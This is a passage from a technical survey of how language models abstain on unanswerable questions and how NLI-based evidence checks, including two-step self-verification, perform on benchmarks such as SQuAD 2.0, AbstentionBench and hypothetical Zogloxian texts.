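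The estimates may still overstate the check's benefit. Sekharan and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, judge answers that did not match a reference. Given the passage, the question and the answer, it scored from 0 to 1 how fully the passage supported the answer. This is close to an evidence check, except that a different model performs it. The judge gave at least 0.95 to 385 of Claude's 426 answers to unanswerable questions and to 517 of Gemini's 564. With that judge as the check and 0.95 as the pass mark, r would be about 0.1, and Claude could gain at most 0.4 points.

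Such a low rejection rate could mean that the same decoys misled both the judge and the models, or that many of the answers were in fact correct. If 7% of the 5,010 questions here were mislabelled, the rate Rajpurkar and colleagues found, about 350 would carry the wrong label, close to the 426 that Claude answered. Sekharan and colleagues did not have people settle the disagreements, so their data cannot distinguish the two explanations. For a strong model, though, part of the remaining h on SQuAD 2.0 may come from errors in the benchmark, and a check that removed answers wrongly marked as errors would raise the score without improving the system.

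Results are worse when the prompt does not ask for abstention and the missing information is less obvious. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers such cases with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. In one, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Replies that pointed out the missing information or added caveats also counted as abstentions.

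Averaged over the datasets, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where abstaining was the right response, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 67% and OpenAI's o1 on 66%. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama 3.1 reaching 66% at 8 billion parameters and 68% at 405 billion. Results varied widely between datasets, from nearly perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

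Training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, while a version with additional reasoning training abstained on 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning version, s1.1, the figures were 71% and 43%. Expressions of doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

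These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the test includes unsolved problems, false premises and matters of opinion as well as missing context, so the figures are not direct estimates of h for a current model reading a passage. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both standard and reasoning models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. Part of the gap between *AbstentionBench* and *SAGE-QA* may therefore come from the instructions rather than the models.

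### Abstention that comes from the prompt

Instructions can also make models abstain on questions that have definite answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025; current version includes models from 2026) asked three models whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of statements. Every question had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell most, from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two datasets. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

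When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models picked the meaningless word almost as often as they had picked "Unknown", and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The effect was also stable, since the models abstained on two thirds of the affected questions in all three repeated runs.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked again about the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But guessing between true and false would get 50% right, so if the models guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer to only about a third of these questions. Much of the abstention may have reflected real difficulty, and the models did abstain more often as the problems needed more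 steps. They also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct label. In the Gemma 4 family, the tendency weakened as the models grew larger.

Moon found a larger effect of wording. When told to abstain unless they were at least 75% likely to be right, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, changing the required likelihood from 50% to 90% moved abstention by less than one percentage point, so offering the reply affected abstention far more than the stated threshold did. A request for brevity without the "I abstain" option cut abstention from 20% to 9%.

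The first step of two-step self-verification also combines a request for brevity with an option to abstain, since its prompt asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the shortest possible answer or "None". Moon's experiment used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave them no context, so the size of the effect may differ here. Any false abstentions caused by offering "None" lower c before the check runs. Asking the answerable questions again without that option would show how many correct answers are lost because of it.

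## Recasting the check as natural language inference

Checking whether a text contains evidence for an answer is close to natural language inference (NLI), with the text as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. But a hypothesis has to be something that can be true or false, and a short answer such as "243 days" is neither unless we know what lasts 243 days. The question contains that information, so the question and answer must first be combined into one statement.

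Chen and colleagues built a system that works in four steps:

1. A question-answering model proposes an answer from the passage.
2. A second model merges the question and the answer into a declarative sentence, which becomes the hypothesis.
3. A third model takes the sentence of the passage that contains the answer and rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. This becomes the premise.
4. An NLI model labels the pair. An answer passes if the label is "entailment". "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as rejection.

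Merging a question and its answer often only takes replacing the question word with the answer. Fixed rules fail on some questions, though. Given one user's question, "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", an older rule-based converter replaced "who" with the name, which produced nonsense. Chen and colleagues instead trained T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, on 86,000 question-answer pairs, and it correctly put the name at the end.

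The rewriting in step 3 spells out what pronouns and incomplete names refer to, so "The series" becomes "The series The Good Place". Using the whole passage as the premise would make this unnecessary, but standard NLI models were trained on pairs of single sentences, and a long premise makes it hard for a person to see why the model accepted or rejected an answer.

### Venus and The Good Place

In slides on the same work, Chen and colleagues use the question "What is the revolution period of Venus in earth days?" The passage gives 224.7 days for Venus to travel around the Sun (its revolution) and 243 days for it to turn once on its axis (its rotation). The question-answering model wrongly picked 243 days.

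| Proposed answer | Hypothesis | Premise, shortened | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 days | The revolution period of Venus in earth days is 243 days. | Venus has the longest rotation period (243 days) | Not entailed |
| 224.7 days | The revolution period of Venus is 224.7 Earth days. | Venus orbits the Sun every 224.7 Earth days | Entailment |

The wrong answer is plausible because it is also a number of days that describes Venus. Stating "revolution period" in the hypothesis makes the mismatch with "rotation period" clear. Under the replacement rule, however, the final label would be "unanswerable", even though the same passage contains the correct figure.

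In the other example, the question is who plays the bad guy in The Good Place, and the proposed answer, Ted Danson, is correct. In the premise, a character named Michael, played by Danson, welcomes a woman to a heaven-like utopia he designed. Nothing in the premise suggests that Michael is the villain, so the NLI model rejects the answer. A benchmark that compares answers with a reference would count this rejection as a mistake, but it is right by the standard of context-faithfulness, because a reader with only that passage could not know the answer.

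Conversion can also introduce errors. When asked how old the vice president of the United States was, the question-answering model returned "Mike Pence". The converter turned this into the statement that Mike Pence is the vice president, which drops the question about age. An NLI model could accept that statement, and the wrong answer would pass. In another example, the question was who wrote The Art of War. The converter left "The work" in the premise without naming the book, and the NLI model rejected the correct answer, Sun Tzu.

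Such failures seem to be rare. The slides give error rates below 5% for merging question and answer and below 10% for rewriting the premise. Chen and colleagues also examined 300 wrong verdicts by hand, 100 from each of three datasets. In each hundred, merging caused 2 or 3 of the wrong verdicts and rewriting caused between 0 and 7. The rates on the slides may be these same figures rounded up. If so, they measure each step's share of the system's mistakes, and the steps themselves could fail more or less often than that.

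### How well the converted check works

This system rejected 78.5% of answers to unanswerable questions and 17.5% of correct answers, the rates used in the earlier estimates of accuracy. Chen and colleagues obtained these rates with an NLI model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of writing, without any examples from SQuAD 2.0. In one case, the model correctly rejected Dyrrachium, a port on the Adriatic, as the answer to which naval base fell to the Normans. The premise did not mention the Normans.

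The results were more mixed when Chen and colleagues used the NLI model to rank answers by confidence. They tested a question-answering model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions, on five datasets. The NLI model's entailment probability was a better guide to correct answers than the question-answering model's own confidence on SQuAD 2.0 and another, deliberately misleading version of SQuAD, but a worse guide on the other three datasets.

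They therefore trained an NLI model on 191,000 converted pairs from Natural Questions, mixed with pairs from MultiNLI, and combined its scores with those of the question-answering model. F1 rose from 81.6 to 87.1 on the 20% of questions the system was most confident about. Part of this gain may come from a more lenient standard of support, because Chen and colleagues labelled a training pair "entailment" whenever the answer was correct. The Good Place pair would get that label even though its premise does not support the answer.

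The 300 wrong verdicts show why the same check can look better or worse on different datasets. In 69 to 77 of each hundred, the check rejected a correct answer. The table sorts these by cause.

| Why the check rejected a correct answer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NLI model misjudged the pair | 39 | 14 | 56 |
| The text did not support the answer | 23 | 42 | 2 |
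| The support was elsewhere in the passage | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| Conversion error | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 77 | 74 | 69 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages gathered from the web, more than half of the rejections of correct answers were justified because the passage did not support the answer. On SQuAD 2.0, where the question writers had the paragraph in front of them, nearly all such rejections were mistakes. The rate at which a check rejects correct answers can therefore overstate its errors when a search engine supplied the passages.

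The third row shows a drawback of using one sentence as the premise. For the question of who sang "It Must Have Been Love", the premise described Roxette as a Swedish duo but left out the song, which the passage mentioned only later. On Natural Questions and a set of biomedical questions, the full passage worked better as a premise than the rewritten sentence. A prompt that gives a language model the whole context avoids this problem.

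Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, applied a similar check to answers from language models of the time. Their verifier, ALIGN, has 355 million parameters and estimates whether one text supports all the information in another. It takes the question followed by the answer as the hypothesis, without rewriting them as a declarative sentence. This was possible because they trained ALIGN on 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets, many of them in that format.

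On SQuAD 2.0, adding ALIGN raised the exact-match score of GPT-3.5 from 52.5 to 67.2 and that of FLAN-T5 from 75.7 to 83.7. These gains are probably inflated, because ALIGN's training data included SQuAD 2.0 and Zha and colleagues chose the rejection threshold on the same questions they tested on.

They then applied that threshold to a simplified version of Natural Questions, and GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 68.6 to 57.4. ALIGN still separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than GPT-3.5 did alone, so the threshold caused the drop. A threshold chosen for the new dataset raised F1 to 71.8. A threshold that works well on one dataset can therefore make the check harmful on another.

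### Deciding whether to trust a retrieved passage

A search engine sometimes returns a passage that misleads the model. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*. The search returned a page about an actor named Jason who played a different character. Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, answered correctly without the page but wrongly with it.

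To fix this, they had the model answer twice, once with the retrieved passage and once from parametric knowledge. A small NLI model then estimated the probability that the passage entailed the question and the passage-based answer. If the probability was 0.5 or more, the system kept that answer, and otherwise it used the one from parametric knowledge. Two-step self-verification uses the same test but returns "unanswerable" when an answer fails it.

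The table shows scores for one version of the prompt on up to 500 questions per dataset. The 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle questions take several steps to answer, such as finding a person's father and then where the father died. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that depend on common sense.

| Dataset | No passage | Top search result | Top result with NLI | Random passage | Random with NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
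| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |

The NLI filter removed almost all of the harm from random passages. It helped more when the prompt's worked examples always included a good passage, because the model then relied on whatever passage it received. With that prompt, a random passage reduced the model's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 13.7, and the filter brought it back to 32.0.

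When the search had worked, the filter was expensive. The top result added 24 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, of which only about 8 survived. One reason is that a question with several steps has several intermediate answers, and the passages had to entail all of them. If a check wrongly rejects a correct statement with probability f, and its errors are independent, then the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one of n correct statements is

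1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With the value of f from Chen and colleagues, 0.175, a chain of three correct statements would fail 44% of the time.

The filter was even stricter in practice. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the NLI model gave an entailment probability below one third for 83% of questions, even with the top search result. Retrieval still improved accuracy on those questions by 12 percentage points. Yoran and colleagues inspected 25 cases from each dataset in which entailment was low but the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half, the passage did entail the answer and the NLI model had missed it. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was right but didn't follow directly from the passage, perhaps because the language model had combined the text with its own knowledge.

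Yoran and colleagues may have made matters worse by not converting each question and answer into a declarative sentence. They joined the two under the labels "Q" and "A", but their NLI model had been trained on ordinary sentences. Chen and colleagues had found that skipping this conversion lowered performance on every dataset.

Training the language model itself involved less of a trade-off. After training on 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA with a mix of good and bad passages, Llama 2 13B scored 66.9 with the top search result and 41.6 with a random one. A version trained and tested without passages scored 42.2.

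### When the label depends on the question

NLI normally compares everything in the hypothesis with the premise, but a check only needs to compare the part that answers the question. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two sentences, "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park". In standard NLI the second contradicts the first, but if the question is where Jack is, they agree.

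In query-conditioned NLI, the model receives the question along with both texts and judges only the content relevant to the question. This matters most for long replies. One pair in the benchmark is a Wikipedia biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty and a biography written by a language model. They agree about his profession but give different birth dates, so the label is "entailment" if the question is about his profession and "not entailment" if it is about his birth date.

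Canby and colleagues converted four existing datasets to this format and tested five models from OpenAI and Google, all from 2024 or earlier. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the five models. For the first two columns of scores, the prompts included a few worked examples. For the last column, the models answered the question from each text separately and then compared the answers without seeing the texts.

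| Dataset | With the question | Without it | Comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (scene descriptions) | 69.2% | 54.6% | 67.3% |
| RobustQA (conflicting documents) | 64.8% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| RAGTruth (replies based on passages) | 72.6% | 67.8% | 58.8% |
| FactScore (biographies) | 79.8% | 59.5% | 73.6% |

Including the question helped on every dataset, and most on the biographies, where each pair of texts comes with 28 questions on average. RAGTruth is the closest to the check in two-step self-verification, since it compares a model's reply with the passages the model worked from. There the question added only about five points, probably because the reply already addressed it. The benefit should be smaller still for a short answer, if the hypothesis preserves what the question asked. In the Mike Pence example it did not, and including the question in the check could have exposed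 the mismatch between a name and an age.

The last column is relevant to checking an answer by hiding it, asking the question again, and comparing the two replies. Suppose one text says that the only girl in the class won the track meet, and another says that Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won it. Asked who won, a model might answer "the only girl in the class" from one text and "Charlotte" from the other. Both answers are correct, but a reader can't tell that they match without the texts. This check is therefore safer when the comparison prompt includes the context.

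These scores are less reliable because some of the benchmark's labels are probably wrong. GPT-4o helped create the labels, and when Canby and colleagues checked samples of 33 to 51 examples per dataset, they agreed with between 76% and 94% of them. The highest score by any model was 82.6%, on the biographies, where they agreed with 84% of the sampled labels, so some of the apparent errors there are probably errors in the labels.

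### Faithful replies that fail entailment

Entailment can be too strict a test even when a reply invents nothing. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a collection of dialogues. The source text says that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes, and the reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Human annotators called the reply faithful because its factual part comes from the source. An NLI model has to reject it because no source text can establish that the speaker loves pancakes.

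Steen and colleagues ran an NLI model on nine datasets of summaries, dialogues and paraphrases. The model gave about 2,700 faithful texts an entailment score near zero and labelled almost all of them neutral. Nearly every text it labelled a contradiction was unfaithful, so a contradiction was much stronger evidence of a problem than a lack of entailment.

They used this by subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment:

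score = P(entailment) − P(contradiction).

A neutral text then scores near 0 and a contradictory one near −1, whereas entailment alone puts both near 0. On one dialogue dataset, the change made a faithful reply 9 percentage points more likely to score above an unfaithful one, but the average gain over all nine datasets was only 1.9 points. Steen and colleagues also inserted phrases like "I love pancakes" into the training data without changing the labels, to teach the model to ignore them. With both changes and an average over 15 runs, their model of about 350 million parameters did slightly better than an NLI model with 11 billion.

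The check on an answer should reject neutral replies, since "the euro" is also neutral when the context only mentions Germany's federal states. The pancake problem arises because the hypothesis contains more than the answer. Removing greetings, opinions and hedges before the comparison solves it while leaving "neutral" as a reason for rejection. The first step in the procedure of Basmov and colleagues kept such additions out by demanding the shortest possible answer.

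For scientific claims, too, a neutral label has to count against the statement. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had a language model break each claim or question into the conditions that must hold, then used an NLI model to compare each condition with the evidence. They treated a neutral label as "missing evidence" and required support for all of a claim's critical conditions.

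On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, accuracy was low, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest of the six language models, did worst at 35.0%. When Abdaljalil and colleagues left each question whole, accuracy with GPT-5.2 rose to 55.0%, so most of the loss came from the conversion. This suggests that the conversion should be no more elaborate than the answer requires.

The results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, are hard to use. Accuracy was about 40% with every language model, but a version that skipped the NLI step and always returned "not enough information" scored 100%. Every claim in the test must therefore have had that label. SciFact also contains supported and refuted claims, so there may have been an error in loading the data.

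### How much inference counts as support

Even a clean hypothesis doesn't settle how much a reader may infer beyond what the text states. The slides by Chen and colleagues include the question of when the game Clash Royale came out in the United States, paired with a text that gives a date for its global release. The slides list this as a case that needs further evidence, though most people would accept the date because "globally" normally includes the United States. A lenient check allows such reasonable inferences, while a strict one requires the text to state the answer.

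Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, compared the two standards using a method called Identify-then-Verify. It judges whether a context is sufficient for a question by looking for what is missing:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads the question and the context five times and states each time what information is missing, if any.
2. A small model turns each statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system selects the statement most similar on average to the other four.
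3. GPT-4o looks for the supposedly missing information in the context.
4. If GPT-4o finds it, the context counts as sufficient. Otherwise it counts as insufficient.

For statement i with vector vᵢ, the average in item 2 is

sᵢ = ¼ Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other four statements and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If no statement is similar enough to the rest, the system can default to "insufficient".

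The check is repeated because single runs were unstable. For example, one article reported that Metallica's earnings in 2004 rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question was how much the band earned from that tour. In one run the model classified the context as sufficient, but in another it responded that the figure might include other income. Such disagreements became more frequent as the number of runs increased to about four, then levelled off.

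This method checks a claim that information is missing, whereas two-step self-verification checks an answer. It can therefore change "insufficient" to "sufficient" and allow an answer to a question the model would have declined, which the replacement rule never does. Verification corrected up to 37% of the errors left after item 2, but the second model, GPT-4o, is much larger than the first, and its greater ability may explain part of that improvement.

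The table compares its accuracy with that of two simpler methods. One asks GPT-4o directly whether the context is sufficient, and the other has a model answer the question or reply "unanswerable". The BBC, Reddit and Yelp questions are often open-ended, and many require an inference. All results in this table use the lenient standard.

| Dataset | Direct judgement | Answer or decline | Identify-then-Verify |
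|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue, full version | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| BBC | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| Reddit | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| Yelp | 61.8% | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

The gains are largest on the inferential questions, but those datasets are small, and the lead on Yelp is about 11 questions. On SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval, the method did much worse than a direct judgement. Jain and Garimella attribute this to GPT-4o's leniency in accepting reasonable inferences that don't count as valid on these two benchmarks.

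Two FaithEval items show that some of the lenient verdicts were better than others. FaithEval created unanswerable questions by removing the sentence with the answer. In one item, the question is what teachers are at high risk for, and the missing sentence named burnout. The remaining text describes stress as a hazard of the job, so "stress" is a defensible answer, and the benchmark's label looks too harsh. In the other, the question is who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. GPT-4o inferred from a list of private and public train operators that the operators own the lines. According to the deleted sentence, the lines were government-owned, so this inference could have led to a false answer.

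Jain and Garimella then told GPT-4o to reject inferences and require an explicit match, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and from 57.6% to 90.2% on FaithEval. The paper's text describes the FaithEval gain as "over 15%", but its tables show a gain of more than 32 percentage points.

The SQuAD 2.0 result is more informative than the FaithEval one, because all the FaithEval items are unanswerable and a stricter check can only raise the score there. On SQuAD 2.0, a check also loses points for rejecting sufficient contexts, and the strict version still scored higher than the direct judgement, though by only 1.2 points. Jain and Garimella give strict results for these two datasets alone. On the BBC, Reddit and Yelp questions, where the answer often has to be inferred, requiring an explicit match would probably cause many false abstentions.

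Asking a model only whether the text "contains evidence" for an answer doesn't specify what counts as evidence, so both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable replies to the Clash Royale question. Someone looking up a clause in a contract could instead ask whether the text states the answer explicitly. Someone trying to learn why a negotiation failed could ask whether a careful reader would infer the answer from the text.

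## Negated, modal and conditional texts

A text can contain the exact words of an answer without saying that the answer is true. "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" mentions women's rights but doesn't establish that the Zogloxians, an invented people, fought for them. A model that only looks for a phrase matching the question will still return "women's rights" as the answer. Basmov and colleagues built their experiment around such sentences and tried two-step self-verification as a remedy.

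### Fifty questions in eighteen versions

The experiment began with 50 simple factual questions from WebQuestions, an existing collection. ChatGPT could answer all of them correctly without a text. One asked what the writer Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. For each question, Basmov and colleagues prepared three one-sentence contexts:

- A supported context agrees with the model's memory: Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.
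- A contradicting context changes the answer: Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights.
- An imaginary context changes the subject, in the question as well as the text: the Zogloxians fought for women's rights.

No model remembers anything about the Zogloxians, so a correct answer must come from the text, and memory can't explain a wrong one.

They then wrote five new versions of every context, none of which answers the question. The table shows the imaginary version, with the conditionals shortened. The question is always "What did the Zogloxians fight for?"

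| Form | Context | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Women's rights |
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None |
| "Unlikely" | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None |
| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None |
| Conditional, if-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might be fairer. | None |
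| Conditional, would-clause | If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None |

The question had to stay the same, because asking what the Zogloxians *might* have fought for would make the modal text answerable again. The researchers used ChatGPT to help with the rewriting, and reviewed and edited each sentence by hand. Three kinds of context in six forms gave 900 context-question pairs.

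The models were two versions of GPT-3.5 (which the paper also calls ChatGPT), GPT-4, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral 8x7B. All date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

### Results with invented entities

Every model scored close to 100 on the affirmative sentences about invented entities. Simple negation lowered the scores only a little, except for Mixtral's. "Unlikely" was harder for most models, especially LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, though GPT-3.5 scored well. Basmov and colleagues suggest that such phrases combine negation with modality, and that GPT-3.5 treated them as negations while the other models treated them more like modals. All the models did far worse on the modal verbs and conditionals, especially the modal verbs.

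In a manual analysis of ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten texts, 94.64% came from ignoring the word or phrase that cancelled the statement. For example, given the would-clause in the last row of the table, the model answered "Women's rights", as if the condition were not there.

The task format may have made the modal results look worse than they should. A model had to return either a phrase from the text or "None", so it could not reply "possibly women's rights", which many people would consider the natural answer. The prompt for LLaMA 2 and Mixtral also specified the words that "best" answered the question, which encourages a model to return the closest match. Basmov and colleagues did not give people the same task, so there is no human score for comparison. This objection is weaker for the conditionals. "If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights" normally implies that they didn't,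 so a careful reader would be unlikely to answer "possibly women's rights".

### Why contradicting texts raised the scores

With real entities, the models' memory also affected the results. On affirmative texts that contradicted memory, GPT-3.5 had an F1 below 70, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. GPT-4 with the other prompt, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral were almost unaffected, so testing only affirmative texts would have made these three look context-faithful.

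On the modal and conditional texts, however, all the models did worst when the text mentioned the answer they remembered, as in "Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights". The same phrase is then in both the model's memory and the text, so the model is more likely to return it. Every model except LLaMA 2 did best when the text contradicted its memory, which is more surprising because such a conflict should not make the word "might" any easier to understand.

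The affirmative texts explain this result. When a plain statement contradicted memory, 93% of the errors were abstentions and 7% were answers from memory. The conflict itself made the models abstain, even though the answer was in the text. On a modal text, abstaining happens to be correct. If a model returns "None" both when the text says that the Deutsche Mark *is* Germany's currency and when it says that the Deutsche Mark *may be*, it gets the modal text right without using the word "may". High abstention on texts that contradict memory is therefore weak evidence that a model understands hypotheticals, and the imaginary texts give a cleaner measure.

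Negated texts led models to make a different mistake, answering from memory. For example, a model told that Wollstonecraft did not fight for immigrants' rights might reply "women's rights", which is true but not in the text. When a negated text contradicted memory, such answers made up 69% of the errors, compared with 16% for texts with "unlikely". LLaMA 2 tended to answer from memory where the other models abstained. These answers made up 30% of its errors, which is why its scores did not rise on texts that contradicted memory.

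Basmov and colleagues propose a tentative account of what the models do. If a model judges that the text doesn't answer the question, it looks for an answer in memory and may give it or abstain. If it judges that the text does answer the question, it compares the text's answer with the one it remembers. It gives the answer if the two agree and often abstains if they differ. This account fits the errors, but it is based on the models' replies, not on measurements of their internal processing.

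### Three prompting remedies

Basmov and colleagues then tried three kinds of prompt on the same texts. Instructed prompting, which tells the model to ignore its own knowledge, improved the results for most models. Two-step prompting, which adds the evidence check to the instructed prompt, improved them further for most models.

The third was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Combined with the instructions, it had beaten instructed prompting for every model on the 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions used to choose the prompts. On the rewritten texts, it helped GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 but made Mixtral worse. The paper lists the same version of GPT-3.5 as both improving and getting worse, presumably by mistake. A prompt that works on ordinary unanswerable questions may therefore not work on hypothetical texts.

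With all three remedies, the models still did much worse on modal and conditional texts than on affirmative and negated ones. The differences between supported, contradicting and imaginary texts shrank somewhat, especially for GPT-4.

Basmov and colleagues cautiously infer from the gain with two-step prompting that models may handle hypotheticals better as NLI than as question answering. This is plausible because a question such as "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" prompts the model to find a phrase that fits, such as "women's rights". In the verification step, the model has to judge how that phrase relates to the text, which should draw its attention to the word "might".

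### Other explanations for the gain

The published scores don't show how many correct answers the check removed. They average only the five rewritten forms, where abstaining is always correct, so removing answers could not have lowered them. Basmov and colleagues give no separate two-step scores for affirmative texts.

The models may have been biased towards answering "no". A hypothetical check with this bias might answer "no" 40% of the time regardless of what the text says.

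| Text | Correct before the check | Correct after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Negated | 90% | 94% |
| Modal | 40% | 64% |
| Affirmative | 95% | 57% |

The average of the first two rows rises from 65% to 79%. Modal texts still score lower than negated ones, though the gap shrinks from 50 points to 30. Basmov and colleagues report the same pattern for most models, but here it comes from a check that doesn't read the text, a problem visible only in the last row.

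Some models are biased towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first with two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and then as yes/no questions. In English, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent named option. GPT-4o chose that option for 37% of the questions and answered "no" to 63%. Four of the five models also favored "no" when asked whether they *disagreed*, so the bias was towards the word itself rather than towards disagreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found the opposite tendency, to agree with the claim in the question, so the bias has to be measured for each model and prompt.

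The gain could also come from having a second chance to abstain. Suppose a model returns "None" for 40% of modal texts, and which ones it declines varies randomly from run to run. If it answers the same question twice and the system abstains whenever either reply is "None", abstention rises to

1 − 0.6² = 64%,

without any NLI. This explanation suits the GPT models better than the other two. Basmov and colleagues ran the GPT models with default settings, under which replies vary, but set the temperature of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral to 0, which removes most of the randomness.

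A model can also answer the wrong question in a yes/no check. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked, "Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but the models often judged whether X was true instead. When X was false and the statement used one of four common expressions of belief, such as "I think", they answered correctly 48.3% of the time. An instruction not to check facts raised this to 80.7%, so the models could do the task when the prompt made it clear.

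An evidence check that goes wrong in the same way will reject "the Deutsche Mark" because Germany uses the euro. If the text has "may be", the rejection is correct but the reason is wrong. The same check would accept "women's rights" for Wollstonecraft even if the text says only that she might have fought for them.

### A test that could separate them

One could test which explanation is right with a fixed set of first answers, half from affirmative texts and half from hypothetical ones, all about invented entities so that the model can't answer from memory. The same answers would then be checked separately with three different second steps: the evidence question, the original question asked again, and a reversed evidence question in which "no" means that the answer should stand, for example "Does the text leave this answer uncertain?"

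| Source of the gain | Correct answers lost on affirmative texts | Gain from repeating the original question | Gain from the reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lean towards "no" | Many | Little or none | None |
| A second chance to abstain | Few | About the same | About the same |
| The NLI form | Few | Smaller | About the same |

The results would also need a score that a fixed reply can't inflate. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, use one that they call the floor:

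floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct).

A model that always gives the same reply scores 0, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. For the evidence check, the floor is the smaller of r (the share of answers to unanswerable questions that it rejects) and 1 − f (the share of correct answers that it keeps). The check in the hypothetical example rejects 40% of everything, so its floor is 0.4.

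The texts also need to include conditionals that assert their main clause, or a model could do well by rejecting every answer from a sentence with "if" in it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", where the pizza is in the oven whether or not anyone is hungry. A matching sentence for this test would be "If you're interested, the Zogloxians fought for women's rights". A good check should keep the answer "women's rights" for this sentence and reject it for the conditionals in the first table.

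### The same models on inference questions

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023), is directly relevant to whether the NLI form helps. The researchers gave models two short texts and asked whether the second was true, false or neutral given the first. The models included LLaMA 2 and the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as in the 2024 experiment.

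In the simplest pairs, the second text replaced part of the first with a word like "someone". For example, "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a boy" implies "Someone has given birth to a boy". Other pairs put the first text inside a longer sentence. Some openings, such as "We are happy that", preserve the inference, because people can be happy that something happened only if they believe it did. Others, such as "I hope" or "I suspect", cancel the inference, so the correct label becomes neutral. A separate set of pairs used adverbs such as "allegedly" and "probably", which also cancel the inference.

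The table shows how often each model gave the correct label. The GPT-4 version is from June 2023 and the GPT-3.5 version from March 2023.

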